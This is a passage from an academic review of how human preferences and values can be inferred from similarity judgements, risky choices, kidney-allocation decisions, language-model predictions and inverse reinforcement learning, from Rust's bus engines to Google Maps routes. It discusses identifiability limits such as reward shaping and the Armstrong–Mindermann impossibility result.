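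Language does not seem to substitute for this training. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested two multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both did about as well as the better unadjusted vision models but clearly worse than the adjusted ones. Studdiford and colleagues asked each of 77 open language models 35,000 questions about 128 of Hebart's objects, giving only the objects' names. Models trained to follow instructions and models with larger attention heads (the parts that relate words to each other) gave more humanlike answers. The total number of parameters and training on images made little difference. Scores on standard tests of ability did not fully explain how similar a model's answers were to people's.

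None of these methods resolves the problems Tversky raised. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not account for context in similarity judgements, and that people and cultures may differ in ways a single average does not show.

### Learning from a few examples

If a learner and a person find the same things alike, the person should need fewer examples to get a point across. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, call this agreement representational alignment and worked out how much it should help. Suppose a teacher describes a new object only by triplets ("it is closer to this than to that"), and the student's own map disagrees with the teacher's on a fraction $\epsilon$ of triplets. Each answer then carries only

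$$C = 1 + \epsilon \log_2 \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

bits of usable information, and the student needs $1/C$ times as many. At 10% disagreement that is 1.9 times as many, and at 30% it is 8.4 times. At 50% no number of triplets is enough. Beyond that, learning gets easier again, because a student who knows that most answers are wrong can reverse them. The theory therefore predicts a U-shape, with moderately aligned models learning worst.

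Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with the ratings that Peterson and colleagues had collected, and found a U-shaped relationship between alignment with those ratings and performance. On pictures chosen because most networks misclassify them, the five most aligned models were right 60% of the time, the five in the middle 10% and the five least aligned 31%. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from one example per class. The link was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used to measure alignment.

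The U-shape is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears. The theory puts the low point at 50% disagreement, but the statistical test measured each model's distance from the average alignment of the 491 models, whatever that was. The theory also explains success at low alignment by having the student reverse the teacher's answers, which ordinary image classifiers don't do. A simpler explanation is that some networks have good features that differ from people's. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human alignment is often sufficient but not necessary for learning well.

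### Learning what people value

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) studied learning what people want, which is a different task from recognising a new kind of animal. It used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or starting a café after years in the coffee business. Two hundred people rated the similarity of all 1,225 pairs. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, including morality, fairness and enjoyability, with 20 people per scale.

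The learner was a simple program that knew nothing about the actions except how similar they were to one another. It predicted the value of new actions from those it had tried:

$$\hat{y} = K_*^{T} K^{-1} y$$

Here $y$ holds the ratings received so far, $K$ the similarities among the actions already tried, and $K_*$ their similarities to the new ones. Suppose the learner has tried only the theft, which people rate 10 for morality, 40 below the midpoint of 50. If the theft's similarity to refusing to pay a taxi driver is 0.8, the learner predicts a rating of 18 for the refusal, 32 below the midpoint. If the similarity is 0.2, it predicts 42 and is much more likely to try the refusal.

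In each run, the learner first spent 1,000 steps choosing among 25 of the actions and receiving noisy versions of people's ratings. Wynn and colleagues then had it choose among the other 25 without further feedback. They repeated this with similarities from 20 language models, whose correlation with human similarity ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. The table gives the correlation between a model's alignment and the average rating of the new actions the learner chose.

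| Value | Alignment over all pairs | Alignment between tried and new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.06 |

As Wynn and colleagues predicted from their theory, agreement about how new actions relate to old ones matters most. With only 20 language models, a few unusual ones could change these correlations substantially. A second test is more convincing because it changed alignment directly. They shifted each embedding model's similarities step by step towards people's, and the learner's performance improved for every model.

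Their simulations are less informative about human values. The "perfectly aligned" similarities came directly from the values to be learned, which assumes what is in doubt. Also, when nine language models picked actions directly from text, most chose almost no immoral ones and the correlation fell to 0.10, presumably because developers had already trained these models on human preferences.

### Alike but not equally wanted

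Of the ten scales, enjoyability is probably closest to what economists mean by preference, and it has the second-lowest correlation. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty has the lowest because it varies from person to person, and the same could be true of enjoyment. This suggests that similarity captures shared moral judgements better than personal tastes.

Another of their comparisons points the other way. Using people's own similarity ratings, the learner chose new actions with an average enjoyability of 60, compared with 42 when it used similarities based only on the length of the descriptions. For morality the averages were 71 and 52, a gain of about the same size, and for difficulty the gain was larger still, from 43 to 66. Human similarity judgements therefore seem to contain information about all three, even if language models closer to those judgements do not always do better.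 (Text length is an erratic baseline, though. In the test on new actions, it was slightly worse than human similarity even at predicting text length.)

All of these are ratings averaged over 20 people, not choices. The cereal study did use choices, and one dimension of its map had no effect on them. A detail that hardly affects similarity can also decide what people want, which is a bigger problem for inferring preferences.

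Take two cartons of milk, one fresh and one a week past its date. Suppose their similarity is $c = 0.95$, and people value the fresh one at +40 and the old one at −40. If the noise in each rating has variance $s^2$ relative to the spread of values in general, and the learner sees $n$ ratings of each carton, a version of Wynn's learner that allows for this noise recovers on average a fraction

$$\frac{1-c}{1-c+s^2/n}$$

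of the true difference. With $s^2 = 0.2$ and one rating each, that is a fifth, so the learner estimates a gap of 16 points instead of 80. It needs 36 ratings of each carton to recover 90% of the gap. If the learner instead gave freshness more weight, so that the similarity of the cartons fell to 0.5, one rating of each would recover 71%. People's similarity judgements would not supply that weight, but their choices among other foods might.

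## Gambles, kidney allocation and how people process features

A shopper can reject a carton of milk because of its expiry date, which the researcher never recorded. Experiments on gambles avoid this problem because the researcher knows every feature the participant sees: each amount they could win or lose, and its probability. But the researcher still doesn't know how participants process those numbers before choosing, and a wrong assumption about this can distort the inferred preferences as badly as a missing feature.

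### A distorted probability that looks like a taste for risk

The oldest theory of such choices multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds up the products. A 5% chance of $100 then has an expected value of $5. Expected utility theory replaces each payoff $x_i$ with its subjective value $u(x_i)$, so a gamble is worth $\sum_i u(x_i)\,p_i$. If a second $50 means less to someone than the first, she will prefer $50 for sure to a coin toss for $100, and economists call her risk-averse. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, also lets people distort the probabilities:

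$$V = \sum_i u(x_i)\,\pi(p_i)$$

Psychologists call $\pi$ the probability weighting function.

Suppose a woman values money in proportion to its amount, so $u(x) = x$, but treats a 5% chance as if it were 13%. She is indifferent between a 5% chance of $100 and $13 for sure. A researcher who assumes she treats the chance as 5% has to explain her indifference by the shape of $u$. If he uses $u(x) = x^r$, he needs $13^r = 0.05 \times 100^r$, which gives $r = \ln 0.05 / \ln 0.13 \approx 1.47$. An $r$ above 1 means each extra dollar is worth more than the last, so he concludes that she likes risk.

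The table repeats this for two other gambles. The weights are illustrative, but as in prospect theory, they are higher than the actual probabilities when those are small and lower when they are large.

| Chance of $100 | She treats it as | Equally good sure sum | Inferred $r$ | His conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | $13 | 1.47 | She likes risk |
| 50% | 42% | $42 | 0.80 | She mildly dislikes risk |
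| 95% | 79% | $79 | 0.22 | She strongly dislikes risk |

If he has only seen her choose among long shots, he will expect her to choose a coin toss for $100 over a sure $50, because the toss would be worth $62 to someone with an $r$ of 1.47, but she will take the $50.

Gambles with a single prize can't fully separate the two explanations, however many probabilities are tested. A man with $u(x) = x^{1.47}$ who treats the three chances as 5%, 28% and 71% would rank all these gambles and sure sums exactly as she does, because his value for each is hers raised to the power 1.47. Gambles with two prizes can separate the explanations. For example, a coin toss between $100 and $50 is worth $63 to her and about $52 to him.

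### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

A researcher therefore needs many different gambles. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, ran what was then the largest experiment on risky choice. Online participants chose between two gambles at a time and received a payment based on one randomly selected choice. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), who reused the data in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, describe 13,006 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. Both teams analysed the 9,831 problems that showed all the probabilities and gave participants feedback.

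Researchers had usually tested one formula at a time. Peterson and colleagues instead trained neural networks that could learn any function a given theory allows. For expected utility, the network learns the curve $u$ and a logit rule does the rest:

$$P(A) \propto \exp\Big(\eta \sum_i u(x_i)\,p_i\Big)$$

where $\eta$ measures how consistently people choose the gamble they value more. Relaxing one restriction at a time gives wider classes of theory. If a wider class predicts new problems better, people must be breaking the restriction. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model predicted the majority's choice.

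| Class of theory | What it allows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any curve $u$ for payoffs | 81.41 |
| Prospect theory | Also any curve $\pi$ for probabilities | 82.33 |
| Context-dependent | Any function of both gambles together | 84.81 |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves for payoffs and two for probabilities, blended according to both gambles | 84.15 |

Probability weighting adds less than one percentage point. The learned curve inflated small probabilities much less than earlier studies suggested, partly because those studies used a different range of problems. Weighting can matter little across a broad mix of gambles and still badly mislead a researcher who studies long shots.

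An intermediate class of models values each gamble separately but can combine its payoffs and probabilities in any way. This class improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory had improved on expected utility. The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. For example, a $20 prize may look large beside a $5 prize but small beside a $90 one. Peterson and colleagues traced most of this effect to the payoffs in the competing gamble. Letting the probabilities interact as well added little.

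The context-dependent network is hard to interpret, so they also built the mixture of theories. It has two payoff curves, one that treats gains and losses symmetrically and one that is steeper for losses. It also has two probability curves, one a straight line and one that inflates small probabilities. Two small networks take both gambles as input and determine how to blend the curves. When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model skips the curves and networks and predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the worse gamble.

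### Guessing can look like context

Choosing a gamble that is worse in every respect probably doesn't reveal a preference for less money. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) suspected that many online participants were choosing carelessly. They trained a neural network on choices from a laboratory study and tested it on the online data, where its mean squared error was about five times as high as on new laboratory problems (0.0277 against 0.0053).

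The online choices were closer to fifty-fifty than the laboratory ones. The difference was clearest when one gamble dominated the other, meaning that, for any given amount, it was at least as likely to pay that much or more. In the laboratory, the dominant gamble typically got 84% to 100% of choices, but online its share ranged from 62% to 97%.

Thomas and colleagues then adjusted the laboratory network with just two numbers. They modelled 27.6% of the online participants as guessing, and multiplied the log-odds of everyone else's choices by 0.62. If the laboratory network gives a gamble a 95% chance of being chosen, the extra noise lowers this to 86% among those who aren't guessing, and including the guessers lowers it to 76% overall. This adjustment closed more than half the gap between the laboratory network and one trained on the online data.

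Guessing might also explain part of the context effect. If 27.6% of people guess, no gamble can get more than about 86% of choices. A logit model that values each gamble separately has no such ceiling, because its prediction approaches 100% as the difference in value grows. A context-dependent network can learn the ceiling, so it would predict better even if nobody's valuation of one gamble depended on the other. But guessing moves shares towards one half and not past it, so it does not directly change which gamble the majority chooses. The context-dependent network also predicted the majority's choice better, which suggests that some of the effect is real.

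### Learned rules for judging patients

Choices about other people's lives have no expected value to judge them against. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026) models how people decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. Earlier interviews had shown that people often simplify the information about the patients. Some consider only whether a patient has any dependents, not how many, and some just count the features that favour each patient.

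In their model, an editing rule $h_i$ first converts each feature into a score. It might give one point for having dependents and none otherwise. A fixed rule then adds up the scores and turns the difference into the probability $H$ of choosing patient 1:

$$H(x_1, x_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \big[h_i(x_{1i}) - h_i(x_{2i})\big]\Big)$$

Here $x_{1i}$ is feature $i$ of patient 1, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function. If $\sigma$ is the logistic function, this is the logit rule for two options, except that the model learns a curve for each feature instead of a single weight.

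Cousins and colleagues derive this form from axioms:

1. *Complementarity.* The order in which the patients appear makes no difference.
2. *Weak transitivity.* The probability of choosing A over C depends only on the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C.
3. *Codomain span.* For any patient and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a possible rival against whom the person would choose that patient with that probability.
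4. *Noninteractive compositionality.* If two features of a patient change, the effect of both changes can be worked out from the effect of each alone.

Under the first three axioms, each patient has a single score, and the probability of choosing one patient over another depends only on the difference between their scores. With a logistic $\sigma$, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. Under the fourth axiom, the score is a sum over features. A weaker fifth axiom can replace the fourth and let some features change how others count. For instance, years of life gained might add to a patient's score only if the patient has no dependents.

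Some of the rules people report don't satisfy these axioms. One simulated decision-maker in the study gives a point to whichever patient would gain more years of life, a point to any patient with dependents and a point to anyone who has waited more than six years, then adds normal noise with variance one. A one-point lead wins 84% of the time. If A, B and C would gain 12, 11 and 10 years and are otherwise alike, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all with probability 84%. In a second case, all three would gain equal years, but A has dependents and a long wait, B has only dependents and C has neither. A beats B and B beats C 84% of the time, as before, but A beats C 98% of the time. This violates weak transitivity, which requires the first two probabilities to determine the third.

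The real data came from two earlier studies with 15 and 40 participants. In the first, participants saw each patient's dependents, expected years of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day and past crimes. In the second, they saw elderly dependents, years gained, years waiting, weekly working hours after the transplant and obesity. Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices, training on 70% of them and testing on the rest. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

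| Model | Study one | Study two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 90 | 90 | 89 |
| Logistic regression | 90 | 89 | 85 |
| Neural network | 89 | 86 | 87 |
| Decision tree | 83 | 79 | 82 |

The two-stage model is clearly more accurate than logistic regression only for the simulated people, whom the researchers had programmed to use thresholds and similar shortcuts. For real participants the two models are almost equally accurate, so accuracy provides little evidence that these people used editing rules.

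The fitted curves are more informative. For one participant in the first study, having one dependent instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one. Years gained mattered only for patients without dependents, and past crimes hardly mattered. The two-stage model predicted 78% of this person's choices and logistic regression 76%. Logistic regression would give each additional dependent the same weight, which could lead to a different recommendation when one patient has one dependent and the other has four.

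### Language models as stand-ins for people

A researcher who only wants to predict choices can skip the editing rules and train a large language model on what people did. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and ten million choices.

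Centaur assigned a geometric mean probability of about 64% to the choices of participants left out of its training, compared with 57% for specialised cognitive models and 56% for the original Llama. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted behaviour well when the researchers changed the story around a task or added a third option to a task that had two in training.

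In these tests, the model is given all of a participant's earlier choices and their outcomes before it predicts the next choice. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why this can be misleading. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often, and the odds switch halfway through the game. The rule "repeat the last choice" predicts most of a sensible player's choices, but a simulated player who follows it may never switch machines. When Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play such a game by itself, it never adapted in some runs. Centaur also made far more errors than people on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data.

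Binz and colleagues had run similar simulations with better results. In a task where players try out two machines, Centaur scored 54.1 points on average and people 52.8. On the same task, Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur didn't reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more turns left. These findings are compatible, since different patterns of choices can produce similar scores.

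Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur without instructions on the four tasks where it had done best, and then with the instructions replaced by an order always to answer "J". In both tests its predictions got worse but still beat those of the cognitive models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns instead of understanding the task. The test with the false order is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the transcript still shows people choosing other answers, and a good predictor of people should take that into account. A third result is stronger evidence: Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the tasks when it was given only the sequence of past answers. That sequence contained no information about the options, so Centaur can't have been using their features, and we can't learn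 what people want from successful predictions of this kind.

Ordinary chatbots make a different mistake, which is to overestimate how closely people follow expected value. Liu, Geng and colleagues asked several language models from 2024 to predict people's choices in Peterson's gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always picking the higher expected value, while people's choices had a correlation of only 0.48. GPT-4o came closer to the human choices when it was asked to predict what monkeys would do.

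Liu and colleagues also had the models infer someone's preferences from a choice among sets of objects. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97. But people also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so a model can match human judgement on this task and still misread the preferences of the woman with the 5% gamble.

Training on human ratings may contribute to the problem. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of open models, each pairing a base model, trained only to continue text, with an aligned version trained further, typically on human ratings. The models predicted 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money. The base model predicted better in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons.

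Aligned models did better than base models when there was no history to consider. They were better in 57 of 71 comparisons on games played once and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. They also tended to do better in the first round of the longer bargaining and persuasion games. The lottery result is consistent with what Liu and colleagues found, because a model can be better than a base model and still be inaccurate.

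Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern with a standard formula for such training:

$$p_{\text{aligned}}(y) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward that raters' approval gives to response $y$, and a smaller $\beta$ gives that reward more influence. Suppose a base model predicts that a player will cooperate with probability 60% and retaliate with probability 40%. If cooperation earns 1 unit more reward and $\beta$ is 0.5, the odds of cooperation are multiplied by $e^2$ and the predicted chance of retaliation falls to 8%. The player is no less likely to retaliate, however.

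Another possible explanation is that base models are better at continuing a pattern, since the prompt contains the player's earlier moves after the first round. Shapira and colleagues leave open which aspect of repeated play gives base models their advantage. Their participants also played against language models, although they were not told for certain that they were doing so.

### Does the distortion belong to the preference?

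Suppose an automated adviser knows that the woman treats a 5% chance as 13%, and someone offers her a ticket with a 5% chance of $100 for $10. She might want it because she overestimates small chances, because she enjoys the hope of winning, or because she cares about a small chance for its own sake. Her choices are the same in each case, so the adviser can't infer the reason from them. If she overestimates small chances, the adviser should warn her that such tickets return only $5 on average. Otherwise, it should let her buy the ticket.

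The context effects support the first interpretation. If the value a person places on a gamble changes with the other options on the screen, it is hard to say which value is really hers. But she may also care about missing a larger prize, in which case the other gamble legitimately affects what she wants. Choosing a dominated gamble is much harder to defend. Kahneman and Tversky called avoiding such gambles "perhaps the most obvious principle of rational choice", and most people who chose one would presumably change their minds if someone pointed out the dominance.

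The answer is less clear for kidney allocation. Someone who considers whether a patient has dependents but not how many may be saving effort, or may believe that counting them would be unfair to smaller families. Cousins and colleagues say that their axioms describe the process a person would prefer to follow, and they ask whether a model that rules out departures from this process matches how people actually decide or an idealised version of that. It seems right to ignore a participant's tendency to choose whichever patient appears first, but the point system that violates weak transitivity might be someone's considered view of fairness.

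Choices alone generally can't settle such questions, and the next section presents an impossibility result that makes this precise. But a researcher can show participants the curves inferred from their choices and ask whether a second dependent really should count for so little. Cousins and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand and trust these curves.

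## Bus engines, map routes and rewards inferred from sequences of choices

The people who chose between gambles or patients faced a separate decision each time. A bus manager who keeps an old engine for another month saves the price of a new one, but next month he faces the same decision with an older engine. To infer what the manager cares about, a researcher has to model how far ahead the manager looks and what he expects to happen.

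John Rust (1987) did this in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*. The manager was Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust had ten years of monthly records of mileage and engine replacements for 104 buses. The state, meaning everything the model knows about a bus in a given month, is the mileage since its last engine replacement, in bands of 5,000 miles. The action is to keep the engine or replace it. Two costs make up the reward:

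$$r(x, \text{keep}) = -\theta x, \qquad r(x, \text{replace}) = -C$$

Here $x$ is the number of the mileage band and $C$ is the cost of a replacement. The running cost $\theta x$ covers maintenance and the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down. The model also multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, for every month Zurcher has to wait for it.

Rust used the odometer readings to estimate how quickly mileage builds up, and assumed that Zurcher expected the same rate. Rust then fixed $\beta$ at 0.9999 and searched for the $C$ and $\theta$ that made Zurcher's decisions most probable. The estimates were about 9.8 for $C$ and 0.0026 for $\theta$, in units set by the size of the noise. By these estimates, an engine with 200,000 miles on it costs only about 0.1 units more per month to run than a new one. Replacing it can still make sense, because the savings continue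 for years.

### The soft Bellman equation

Each month Zurcher also knows things that are missing from Rust's data, such as a mechanic's report or a free bay in the workshop. The noise term $\varepsilon(a)$ stands for their effect on action $a$. Write $p(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The value of an action, apart from this month's noise, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

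$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

$V(s')$ is what Zurcher can expect from state $s'$ before he learns next month's noise. Since he will pick the action with the highest $Q + \varepsilon$, it is the average of that maximum. If the noise terms are independent Gumbel variables, as in the logit rule, the probability that the best action comes out below some level $u$ is a product of Gumbel probabilities:

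$$\prod_a \exp\!\big(-e^{-(u - Q(s,a))}\big) = \exp\!\Big(-e^{-\left(u - \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\right)}\Big)$$

The right side is another Gumbel distribution, shifted by $\ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. If the noise averages zero, this shift is the average of the maximum, and substituting for $Q$ gives the soft Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp\Big( r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big)$$

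The ordinary Bellman equation, which has no noise, takes the largest of the values in the brackets instead. $V$ appears on both sides, so a computer starts from a guess and applies the equation repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\beta$, so there is exactly one solution. At $\beta = 0.9999$ this process is very slow, and economists use faster methods. The logit rule, with $Q(s,a)$ as the utility, then gives the probability of each action.

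### The same equation from maximum entropy

Machine-learning researchers reached this equation from a different starting point. Ziebart and colleagues (2010) considered a learner who knows the average feature totals of some demonstrations, such as miles driven or hills climbed. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and many policies would produce the same totals. Ziebart and colleagues chose the most random one, because choosing it adds no assumptions beyond what the demonstrations show. They measured randomness by entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$, where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of action $a$.

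Solving this problem gives each feature a weight, and the resulting policy maximises the weighted features plus the entropy. To see that it is a logit rule, take a single state and let $\pi^*(a) = e^{Q(a)}/\sum_b e^{Q(b)}$. Then for any policy $\pi$,

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\big[Q(a) - \ln \pi(a)\big] = \ln \sum_a e^{Q(a)} - \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^*(a)}$$

The last sum is never negative and is zero only if $\pi = \pi^*$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Its value is the same logarithm of a sum as before. Rawat and Rust show that the equivalence extends to estimation. The weights that make the demonstrations most probable are also the ones that reproduce the feature totals.

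The noise means different things in the two fields, as in the example of the two trains. Suppose keeping and replacing an engine both have a $Q$ of 0. The equation gives $V = \ln 2$, or about 0.69, which is more than either action is worth without the noise. Economists attribute the 0.69 to Zurcher's extra information, which lets him pick whichever action suits him better that month. In maximum-entropy IRL, it is a bonus for acting unpredictably, and Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why a person should care about being unpredictable. An earlier method, Bayesian IRL, computes $Q$ from the ordinary Bellman equation and adds noise only to the final choice, so the noise represents mistakes that the person does not foresee.

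### Route choices in Google Maps

Zurcher's decision problem had two actions and two unknown costs. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2024) applied IRL to the whole road network, using 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application of IRL. The inferred preferences reflect trade-offs among traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

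With the new rewards, the suggested route exactly matched the one a traveller took 16–24% more often in relative terms, so a match rate of 50% would rise to between 58% and 62%. Much of the model's size comes from giving individual road segments their own reward. In Nottingham, for instance, the map data marked one road as private because it had a gate, so the app sent drivers on a long detour. The gate was almost never closed and people regularly drove through, so the model learned a large positive reward for that segment.

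Like the unobserved quality term in the car study, a segment's own reward can make up for a wrong or missing feature even if nobody knows what that feature is. It also has the same limits. A road that opens next year has no trips from which to learn its reward. A match rate shows only that the model predicts routes well, and as with Google's hotel lists, some of the choices may reflect the company's own earlier suggestions.

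### Different rewards, identical behaviour

We can fit the observed choices perfectly by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability, $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$. The soft Bellman equation then gives $V = 0$ everywhere, so the logit rule returns exactly the observed behaviour. But this reward only restates the choice probabilities, so we can't learn from it what the person wants.

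More generally, take any function $h$ of the state and define

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') - h(s)$$

Replacing $r$ with $r_h$, which machine-learning researchers call potential-based reward shaping, does not change the person's behaviour. Suppose a woman can walk home by a path through a park on the left or a road on the right, and $\beta = 0.9$. In one account, she is indifferent between the two routes. In another, choosing the left path gives her 4.5 units of pleasure, and leaving the park one step later gives her 5 units of displeasure, which are discounted to 4.5 when she chooses. Both accounts predict that she goes left half the time.

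Suppose the council reroutes the left path so that it no longer enters the park. The first account still predicts a 50% chance that she goes left. The second predicts 99%, because she gets the 4.5 for going left and never has to leave the park. Her walks on the old path could not have shown which prediction was right, however many we observed.

Researchers therefore have to add assumptions. Zurcher's choices between two actions in 90 mileage bands provide 90 independent probabilities, but there are 180 unknown rewards, one for each action in each band. Rust reduced the 180 to two parameters by assuming that running costs are linear in mileage and that the replacement cost is constant. Alternatively, a researcher can assume that the reward of one action is known in every state. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) did this for readers of serial fiction by setting the reward for giving up on a story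 to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit the data perfectly and still mispredict behaviour under a new policy. Some forecasts are the same for every set of rewards that fits the data, but a researcher has to check which ones.

The estimates depend as much on the discount factor. Rust also fitted a version in which Zurcher ignores the future, with $\beta = 0$. Its fit was only slightly worse, with a log-likelihood of −6,062 against −6,055, but it put $\theta$ at 0.070, about 27 times the far-sighted estimate. A manager who ignores the future will pay for a new engine only if the old one is very expensive to run this month. The difference in fit favours the far-sighted version, but this result depends on the assumed form of the costs. Economists usually fix the discount factor in advance, although it can be estimated under certain restrictions on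 rewards.

They also usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the true probabilities. When the reward is obvious, a researcher can drop this assumption and infer the beliefs instead. For example, Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game, and estimated what servers believed about their chances when they aimed in different directions.

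Watching the same person in a changed environment is better evidence than any of these assumptions. If the council moved the path, the woman's choices afterwards would favour one account over the other. Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that two environments are enough to identify a reward up to a constant if the effects of actions differ sufficiently between them. The proof assumes that the person's reward stays the same in both environments, and that her discount factor and her way of making decisions are known.

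### Can simplicity separate preferences from biases?

*Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) examines the case where the researcher does not know how the person makes decisions. It splits an explanation of behaviour into a reward $R$ and a planner $D$, a procedure (including any biases) that turns rewards into behaviour. The researcher observes only the resulting policy $\pi = D(R)$.

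Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. Zurcher may want to keep costs down and be fairly good at it. He may want to replace engines at exactly the mileages where he replaced them, and be perfectly rational. He may want to maximise costs and always do the opposite of what he wants. Or his planner may ignore the reward and output $\pi$, in which case he could want anything. All four explanations would fit unlimited data on his behaviour, even in every possible environment.

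When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this would not rule out the strange explanations, because they are no more complicated than the correct one. They measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program. Given a program that reproduces Zurcher's behaviour, a few extra lines turn it into a planner that ignores rewards, or into a reward for doing whatever he does. A program for the correct explanation also has to encode which parts of his behaviour are mistakes. The behaviour does not contain that information, so this program is probably longer.

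Kokotajlo (2019) replied in *Occam's Razor May Be Sufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that the shortest program for someone's behaviour may itself work by combining goals with a way of pursuing them. If so, the explanation that Zurcher loves whatever he does contains the correct explanation plus some extra lines, so the correct one is simpler. This is a reasonable answer to two of the strange explanations, although the correct one is only a few lines shorter. It is a weaker answer to the third, in which the sign of the reward is reversed and the planner minimises it. That change adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so simplicity gives hardly any reason to think that Zurcher wants low costs rather than high ones. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that researchers need some assumption about how behaviour relates to preferences, and that they cannot get it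 from the behaviour itself.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for the weakest such assumption that works. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. If we model him as heavily discounting the future, we might infer that he enjoys writing through the night. The researchers wanted a neural network to learn the student's planner from data instead of guessing his bias.

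They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This assumption does not rule out the reversed explanation, because a person who minimises $-r$ does so in every task. They therefore tried two additions. In one, they first trained the network on tasks where the person's reward was known. In the other, they started with the network as a model of an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

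They tested both on simulated people who moved around small grids with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. Some of these people were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Six chose the best action according to their own biased calculations, and the other six planned in the same ways but chose noisily. The table shows the reward obtained by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. Each figure is the average of the published results for one group of six.

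| Model of the person | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal, neural planner | 87 | 47 |
| Assumed noisily rational, neural planner | 75 | 85 |
| Learned, some rewards known | 87 | 92 |
| Learned, starting near optimal | 87 | 86 |
| Assumed optimal, exact planner | 96 | 48 |

Learning the planner was safer than assuming the wrong one. Shah and colleagues still concluded that the errors of neural planners outweigh this benefit, because an exact planner did well in the first column. The second column supports a more favourable view of learning, because real people are noisy and the exact planner earned less than half the available reward from noisy people.

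The researchers also removed the near-optimal start, which made the impossibility result visible. When the simulated person was optimal, the network with this start predicted 64% of his moves after the walls had changed, and its inferred rewards earned 88% of the maximum. Without the start, it predicted 72% of the moves and earned 3%. The model that predicted him better had learned almost nothing about what he wanted. The exact planner did the reverse, with 26% of moves and 98% of the reward. (Several moves are often equally good, which keeps all the prediction scores low.)

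### When a small error in the model does great damage

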